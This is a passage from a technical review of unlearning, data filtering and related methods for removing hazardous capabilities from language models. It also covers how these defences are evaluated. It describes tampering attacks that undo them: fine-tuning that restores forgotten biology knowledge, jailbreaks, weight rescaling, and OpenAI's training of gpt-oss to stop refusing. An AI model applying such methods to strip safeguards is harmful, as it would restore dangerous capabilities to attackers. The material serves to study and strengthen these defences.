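A filter has to recognize hazardous text to keep it out. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, is designed to tolerate some mistakes. It trains on everything but controls which parts of the network learn from which text. In its simplest form, the change that example $i$ makes to weight $w$ is

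$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\alpha_i(w)\,g_i(w)$$

where $g_i(w)$ is the gradient, $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha_i(w)$ is 1 if the weight may learn from that example and 0 if it may not. The whole network still takes part in the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues used this to prepare a skill for deletion in three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
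2. Train the model on all the data. On chosen words in the forget set, reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on permitted text to repair the damage.

The first test used a model with 28 million weights and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of these stories were labeled, the method outperformed all the alternatives, including filtering out the labeled stories.

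It could do this because unlabeled text tends to change the same weights as labeled text on the same subject, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another experiment, they routed a single word, "California", into one channel of a model's running total. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

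Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each layer, it reserves a few neurons and an attention head for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on the label:

| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as permitted | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
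| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row matters because it prepares the rest of the network to work without them.

Once labeled examples have made the reserved weights useful for a hazardous subject, the model also relies on those weights to process unlabeled text on that subject. They therefore receive most of the update from that text, even though nothing forces it there. Shilov and colleagues checked this by switching off all masking in a trained model and measuring the gradients. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger gradients from unwanted text than the other weights did.

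They then measured how much of the unwanted knowledge remained after deletion. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted skill, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share that remained fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although even the largest of these is tiny by current standards.

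For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
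| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM slightly weakened the model's general ability, which could have slowed relearning. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues compared it with models trained on filtered data, whose training they stopped early so that all the models were equally good at general text. The SGTM model at first recovered biology faster than the model trained on data filtered only for biology, and then its recovery matched that model's. They infer that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

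### Separate weights for each source

Gradient routing and SGTM require developers to decide before training which subject they may want to remove. The NULLs design in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) postpones part of that decision. Each layer has a backbone of neurons that are always active and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own small random selection of sinks.

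In the largest test, a model with 1 billion weights had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks per layer, and each of about 6 million articles used 100 of the sinks. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average. When a fact appears in only one article, training on the other articles therefore interferes little with that article's sinks, but it keeps changing the backbone. The sinks learn the fact first, which leaves the backbone little to learn from it. Facts that recur across articles accumulate in the backbone.

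To unlearn an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts that appeared only in that article and kept those that also appeared in other articles. Some facts unique to the article survived, but a model retrained without it could usually infer those too. NPO and gradient ascent damaged shared and unique facts at about the same rate.

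Ghosal and colleagues tested relearning on another model, trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, with the books treated as one source. They switched off the books' sinks, fine-tuned the model on part of the books' text and measured how well it predicted another part. The model improved at nearly the same rate as one that had never seen the books. In an ordinary model unlearned with NPO, the same fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within ten steps.

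Switching off sinks would not protect an open-weight model, because anyone could switch them on again. The developer would have to set them to zero, which would also remove them for every other source that uses them. If each article uses 100 of 8,000 sinks, permanently deleting the sinks of 100 articles would remove about 72% of all the sinks. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore probably have to treat a hazardous subject as a single source from the start. Ghosal and colleagues list removal requests that do not match the original sources as an open problem.

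### Copying an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something also relearns it like a model that never did. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random starting weights, to copy the English-only model, including its outputs on Korean text.

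Both students came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but their weights still differed greatly. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The researchers got the same result when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division and the permitted one was addition and subtraction.

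A developer usually has no teacher model that never saw the hazardous text, but can use an unlearned model instead. The unlearned model's outputs no longer show the skill, so a student trained on them from random weights has little chance to learn it. Training a student this way slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried, but it worked less well when the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher solved only 62% of permitted problems and still solved 6.8% of forbidden ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

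Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. If $\theta$ is its weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

and learns to copy the undamaged version. A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the original and takes longer to repair, while $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise and matters less. At the strongest settings, this was about as resistant to relearning as training on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

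Results were weaker on WMDP. The method slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

Developers who already distill their models could unlearn the skill before distilling with little extra work. But many start the student from the original model's pruned weights, as Bielik-Minitron-7B's developers did. Such a student might keep more of the hidden skill than one that starts from random weights.

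### Missing information does not guarantee slow relearning

These tests treat a model that never learned the material as the standard. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether the absence of information guarantees that relearning will be slow. They define recovery time as the number of training steps an attack needs to bring the loss on the target task down to a chosen level $\epsilon$:

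$$\tau^\epsilon(\theta) = \min\{t : L(\theta_t) \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights after $t$ steps. Information means mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if knowing a model's internal activity doesn't reduce uncertainty about the right answers.

A network with two weights shows why this is not enough. Suppose it outputs $abx$, every input $x$ is either 1 or −1, and the task is to output $x$ itself. The loss and its gradients are

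$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. With a step size of 0.01, the first training step raises $a$ to 0.01, so the product $ab$ is also 0.01. The product reaches 0.9 after about 150 steps.

If we multiply $b$ by 10 and divide $a$ by 10 before training, $a$ stays at zero, and so does the output for every input. But the gradient for $a$ is now ten times larger, so the first step raises $a$ to 0.1. The product is then $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and the network has learned the task perfectly in one step. The factor of 10 applies twice because $b$ multiplies both the gradient for $a$ and the effect of $a$ on the output.

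The two versions compute the same function and contain the same information, but one recovers in one step and the other in about 150. If both weights are zero, the output is still the same, but ordinary training never learns the task, for the same reason that a completely deleted neuron can't grow back. A guarantee based only on information would have to set the same minimum recovery time for every version, so that minimum could be no more than one step.

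Larger models also contain weights that the developer or an attacker can rescale against each other without changing the output. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a small language model they had trained to lose the distinction between two news topics. In a single comparison, the model relearned the distinction in 25 steps after rescaling, down from 280. Without rescaling, the unlearned models took 252 steps on average, while a version that had never learned the distinction took 75. That version was much worse at recognizing other topics, so the comparison is imperfect, but never having learned something evidently doesn't make learning it slow.

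The order of training can matter too. In a toy model, Rosati and colleagues placed one harmful example early or late in a series of harmless ones. The harmless examples that followed shrank its effect without erasing it, so the harmful answer could still be recovered exactly from the final weight, wherever the example had been. Recovery took longer when the example came early.

### The retest of Deep Ignorance

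Rosati and colleagues applied the argument to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They fine-tuned both on most of WMDP's biology questions and held back 100 for testing. They then repeated the experiment with rescaled versions of the two models, intended to make the filtered one learn faster and the unfiltered one learn more slowly. Neither rescaling changed the models' outputs before fine-tuning.

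| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model did worse than the original filtered one on the held-out questions, even though it had trained on the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the published resistance is an artifact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

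That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The experiment covered one pair of models, with three runs of each version and 293 steps of plain gradient descent, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested up to 10,000 steps of training on research papers. Many common training methods adjust the step size for each weight, which would make rescaling matter less. In the two-weight example, such a method would reduce the advantage on the first step from 100-fold to 10-fold. Rosati and colleagues say that other methods need their own analysis.

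They also did not test an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the version of each model that learns fastest, and the unfiltered model might then regain its lead. On the held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, although the gap could be due to chance, given so few runs and questions.

A rising score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained hazardous knowledge. The retest used WMDP's original biology questions, on which picking the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model did no better than that on held-out questions, scoring 45.3%, and some of the later gains could also come from learning how the answers are written.

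The *Deep Ignorance* researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The mathematical point holds either way, since information alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. The retest is also good reason to distrust a recovery time measured with only one scaling of the weights. It doesn't show that the missing facts are hidden in filtered models, and an attacker would still have to find data to teach a model those facts.

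### Comparison with pruning

SGTM ends with structured pruning, but the developer already knows which neurons and attention heads to delete. In the Wikipedia model, these were 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads in each layer. Pochinkov and Schoots had to find the neurons for coding in a finished model, and deleting them also substantially worsened its performance on other text.

Choosing in advance where a skill goes also reduces the two problems that make pruning imprecise, superposition and redundancy. In superposition, unrelated skills share neurons. Under SGTM, the model can't use the reserved neurons on text labeled as permitted, so it has to learn the permitted skills without them. In redundancy, the network holds backups of a skill. Under SGTM, training on text labeled as hazardous doesn't change the remaining weights, so it can't create a backup there. Weight-sparse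 transformers also make skills easier to separate, but their developers don't choose in advance where each skill goes.

Pruning and filtering also differ in what they remove well. Orgad and colleagues could prune away a model's tendency to write harmful answers much more cleanly than its factual knowledge. Filtering has worked for biological facts but done little to prevent toxic behavior, so the two may be more useful together than as alternatives.

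### Costs

Filtering, SGTM and NULLs all require training a model from scratch, so they can't repair one that already exists. Distillation can start from a finished model, but it still took more than half the computation of a full training run in the tests where it worked best. Pruning or unlearning can take minutes or hours. Filtering the data takes little computation, but a developer who later decides that another subject is dangerous has to train the model again.

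Classifiers can miss hazardous documents and flag harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser setting would keep more harmless text but miss more hazardous text. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may reduce this problem. *DETER* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which token filtering removed the unwanted skill with less damage to permitted ones, and worked better in larger models. *DETER* itself tests training against the hazardous text periodically to make the subject harder to learn later.

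The loss of permitted knowledge is greatest in subjects close to the removed one. Shilov and colleagues measured this loss as the share of training computation that an ordinary model could give up and still match the model being tested. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the loss was 7% when they filtered out only biology, 38% with SGTM, and 67% when they filtered out those subjects too. On general knowledge, the SGTM model lost about 5%, while both filtered models improved because they spent more of their training on general knowledge.

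SGTM can also produce a second model for vetted users, such as medical researchers, because the full version exists until the developer deletes the reserved weights. But with the strictest masking, even the full version was poor at biology, with a loss of 85%. Looser masking reduced the full version's loss to 30%, and the loss after deletion was still 88%.

None of these methods prevents a model from using hazardous material that someone puts in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that were easy to answer given the summary of a research paper, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the summary, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. For a closed model, the ability to use supplied text can be useful, because the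 company can give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

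## How can one tell whether a capability is gone or only hidden?

No single test is conclusive. The most informative one is to retrain the unlearned model alongside a comparable model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model improves faster, it probably still had some of the capability. Other tests can expose a hidden capability but can't rule one out. Researchers also run these tests in so many different ways that the results are hard to compare, as happened earlier in pruning research.

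### Faults shared with pruning research

Blalock and colleagues could not determine from the literature which pruning method was best. The 81 papers they reviewed used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most popular combination, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 of them.

Even papers that used the same network were often not comparable. "Percent pruned" meant the share of weights removed in some papers and the share left in others. Estimates of how much computation AlexNet needs differed by a factor of four. Changing the fine-tuning settings could alter a result nearly as much as changing the pruning method. In one of Blalock and colleagues' own experiments, different random seeds gave accuracies of 61% and 88%. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, also attribute the confusion to badly chosen training settings and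 unfair comparisons.

Most of these faults recur in unlearning research. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how 17 earlier papers tested their models. Only one tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, two looked for it in the model's internal activity, and none tried jailbreaks or another language.

Differing units also make results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues point out that papers measure resistance in tokens, steps, computation or effort. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best hold up for only several hundred training steps. A step can use one example or many, so the size of this discrepancy is unclear.

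Which unlearning method looks best can also depend on the text used to attack it. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods like NPO are generally better at resisting relearning from text on the forgotten subject, while methods that scramble internal activity are better at resisting fine-tuning on other text.

Unlearning research is less fragmented than pruning research in its choice of data because many papers use WMDP or TOFU, but any flaw in those benchmarks affects much of the field. Blalock and colleagues responded to the confusion in pruning by releasing ShrinkBench, a shared set of tests. *TamperBench* (2026) does something similar for attacks on language models. Casper and colleagues say no such toolkit yet covers the full range of attacks.

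### Benchmark scores

A low benchmark score shows only that a model fails those questions in that format. Lynch and colleagues demonstrated this on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its developers had tested how well it could continue text about the books, and it scored 77% lower than the original model. But a high score required terms specific to the books, which the training had taught the model to avoid. On short trivia questions about the books, it did slightly better than the original.

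Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine forgetting and side effects in one score:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, and $W$ is accuracy on WMDP biology. $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, with half the weight on a test of written answers. A score of 1 means the unlearned model can only guess on WMDP and has lost none of its general ability.

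For example, representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, lowered WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01. Its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$, which is nearly perfect. But the formula doesn't test whether an attack can recover the knowledge, so a model whose knowledge is well hidden can score as high as one whose knowledge is gone.

The written test matters because multiple-choice exams can miss severe damage. Che and colleagues' best TAR model scored 54% on MMLU, down from the original model's 64%, but the score for its written answers fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

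### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict an answer from another model's internal activity. It can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the output. Lynch and colleagues' probes predicted the answers to easy questions as accurately from the Harry Potter model as from the original.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a probe for each layer to write out whole answers, using part of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. The probes recovered supposedly forgotten answers on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark that includes news articles. The paper warns that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while such a probe can still recover the answers.

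A very small output can carry information too. Suppose a detector's output is 0.02 when a feature is present and 0.01 when it is absent. Both are close to zero, but a threshold of 0.015 separates them. *Hidden not Deleted* therefore recommends testing inputs with and without the feature, and judging the size of the outputs separately from how well they distinguish the two cases.

A successful probe may have learned the answers itself or picked up clues in the questions. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If a probe scores 70% on an unlearned model and 68% on a model that never saw the material, only the 2-point difference is evidence of remaining knowledge.

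An unsuccessful probe is weaker evidence still, because a probe reads the activations that a prompt produces, not the weights. RMU scrambles those activations, so a probe may find nothing even though the weights could still produce the answer. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), the probe's reading after RMU or NPO fell to the level for facts the model had never known. The paper classifies this as erasure because no prompt brings the knowledge back, though it acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. But Łucki and colleagues had restored an RMU model's full score without changing its weights.

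Kaleem's small models also relearned the facts quickly after probes had found no trace of them. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) argues more generally that no single measurement of this kind reliably predicts whether an attacker can recover the knowledge.

### Batteries of attacks

Che and colleagues attacked 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six perturbed the model's internal activations, pruned the model with Wanda or fine-tuned it. The table gives the WMDP biology accuracy of the best version from each of four unlearning methods, along with its score from the formula above.

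| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

The two methods with the highest scores lost nearly all their effect. Someone who tried only prompts would have judged representation rerouting almost unbreakable. Every method that preserved general ability could be reversed by more than 30 points within 16 steps of fine-tuning, and a single step restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted most attacks but badly damaged the model.

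Attacks on the weights are useful for testing closed models too, because they help estimate what an undiscovered prompt could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much capability as the best of five prompt attacks in 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute in 60. Fine-tuning therefore usually, but not always, gives a cautious estimate.

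Testing with many attacks can be less thorough than it looks. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, so many of the attacks exploited related weaknesses. All the models they tested also came from the same original model.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes reporting the highest accuracy across several jailbreaks, along with a test of permitted knowledge close to the forgotten subject. The highest score is the relevant one, but also the most inflated by luck. A model guessing on about 1,270 four-choice questions would average 25%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The best of 11 independent sets of guesses would average about 27%, so a two-point rise over chance isn't evidence of recovery.

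### Relearning speed and the anamnesis index

The simplest measure of relearning is the time an unlearned model takes to regain its original accuracy on the forget set. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, calls this measure easy to understand but weak. A model may regain most of its accuracy almost at once and then take a very long time to recover the last few points.

The anamnesis index addresses this by allowing a margin. It also compares the unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the forget set:

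$$\text{AIN} = \frac{r(M_{\text{unlearned}},\, M_{\text{original}},\, \alpha)}{r(M_{\text{never trained}},\, M_{\text{original}},\, \alpha)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of training batches a model needs to come within $\alpha$ percent of the original model's accuracy. An index near 1 suggests effective unlearning, and one far below 1 suggests information remains. An index far above 1 is no better than one near 1, because it may mean unlearning changed the weights too much.

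The denominator is needed because relearning can give a model a capability it never had, so recovery alone doesn't prove that the capability was hidden. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) trained image classifiers without one class of images and then applied two relearning methods. Across ten classes, one method brought accuracy on the missing class to between 39% and 86%, and the other to between 4% and 54%.

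The comparison can also give opposite results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) reports that, after the same amount of retraining, unlearned image generators recovered less than a never-trained model on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces.

Lynch and colleagues lacked this comparison. After they fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the books, it performed nearly as well as the original. But 8,000 sentences are about a tenth of the books, enough that they could have taught a good deal to a model that had never read them.

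### An invented example with three relearning curves

The following numbers are invented. Three models take a four-choice test on a hazardous subject. The original knows the subject and scores 65%. The unlearned model and the never-trained one both score 25%, the same as guessing. We fine-tune all three on text about the subject, and their accuracy in percent follows these formulas:

$$\text{original} = 65, \qquad \text{unlearned} = 25 + 40\,(1 - e^{-x/10}), \qquad \text{never trained} = 25 + 40c\,(1 - e^{-x/100})$$

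The amount of training, $x$, is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The standard learning rate is 1. The share of the tested facts that the text contains is $c$. With all the facts in the text ($c = 1$) and the standard learning rate, the results are:

| Steps | Original | Unlearned | Never trained | Unlearned minus never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
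| 0 | 65% | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| 10 | 65% | 50% | 29% | 21 points |
| 25 | 65% | 62% | 34% | 28 points |
| 100 | 65% | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| 300 | 65% | 65% | 63% | 2 points |

Comparing the unlearned model only with the original would be misleading. The unlearned model starts 40 points behind, which looks like complete removal, and has caught up after 300 steps of training, which looks like complete failure. But the never-trained model also starts 40 points behind and nearly catches up. The original's curve shows how much there is to recover, but not whether a model recovered it from its own weights or learned it from the training text. Only the unlearned model's lead over the never-trained model is evidence that it recovered the capability from its weights.

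This lead depends on the learning rate. After 25 steps, it is 28 points at the standard rate. At a tenth of that rate, neither model has learned much, and the lead is 8 points. At ten times the rate, both have learned nearly everything, and the lead is 3 points. The two models are the same at all three rates, so a researcher who tried only one rate could easily conclude that almost nothing was hidden.

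The unlearned model's lead also depends on how many of the tested facts the retraining text contains. If the text contains only 5% of them ($c = 0.05$), the never-trained model can't get above 27% however long it trains. The unlearned model still reaches 65%, and its lead grows to 38 points. It does better because the text only has to unblock what it already knows. Deeb and Roger used the extreme case, testing only facts that were absent from the retraining text.

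With $c = 1$ and a 5% margin, the target for the anamnesis index is 61.75%. The unlearned model needs about 25 steps to reach it and the never-trained one about 251, so the index is 0.1. But if a researcher checks accuracy only after each full pass through the data, which takes 300 steps, both models have reached the target by the first check and the index is 1. With $c = 0.05$, the never-trained model never reaches the target, so the index is undefined. Reporting whole accuracy curves at several learning rates and amounts of data avoids these problems.

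These formulas leave out several complications of real models. A high learning rate can damage a model, and the best rate may differ between the unlearned model and the never-trained one. Unlearning may also have harmed general ability, which would slow relearning and make the removal look deeper than it is. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiments show that relearning speed can change even when a model's knowledge does not. Large language models also rarely have a matched never-trained model for comparison.

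### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and measured the result, rather than testing whether a capability was gone. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who report this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

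Researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward a model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained one version of the model on biology with a web browser and another on hacking exercises.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, but it about matched o3 on average in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. The hacking version barely improved, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools.

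OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach that level either. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The test also gave a rough check on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but not in o4-mini's, and the two models have similar general ability. After both were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology, so halving the data seems to have removed little of the capability. But the models may differ in other ways, and neither was a control trained without any of the biology text.

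Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try putting back the documents that had been filtered out. The result also reflects the methods of August 2025, and anyone who downloaded the weights can attack them with later methods.

In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

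### What a failed attack establishes

If $T$ is the set of attacks that someone tried and $A$ is the set of all attacks an adversary could afford, then

$$\max_{a \in T} S(a(M')) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} S(a(M'))$$

where $S(a(M'))$ is the hazardous score of the unlearned model after attack $a$. Testing measures the left side, but safety depends on the right. One more attack can raise the measured maximum but never lower it. A successful attack therefore proves that the score can be restored at that cost, while a failed one shows only that this attack, with these settings and this budget, was not enough.

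TAR, for example, withstood its developers' attacks but failed when Qi and colleagues retested it. Fine-tuning also restored lost capabilities in many of Xu and colleagues' models after lighter methods had failed to do so.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a capability is gone if the same attack succeeds on a model whose knowledge is known to be only hidden. The attack in the gradient-sealing experiments did not pass this check, because it barely worked even against RMU.
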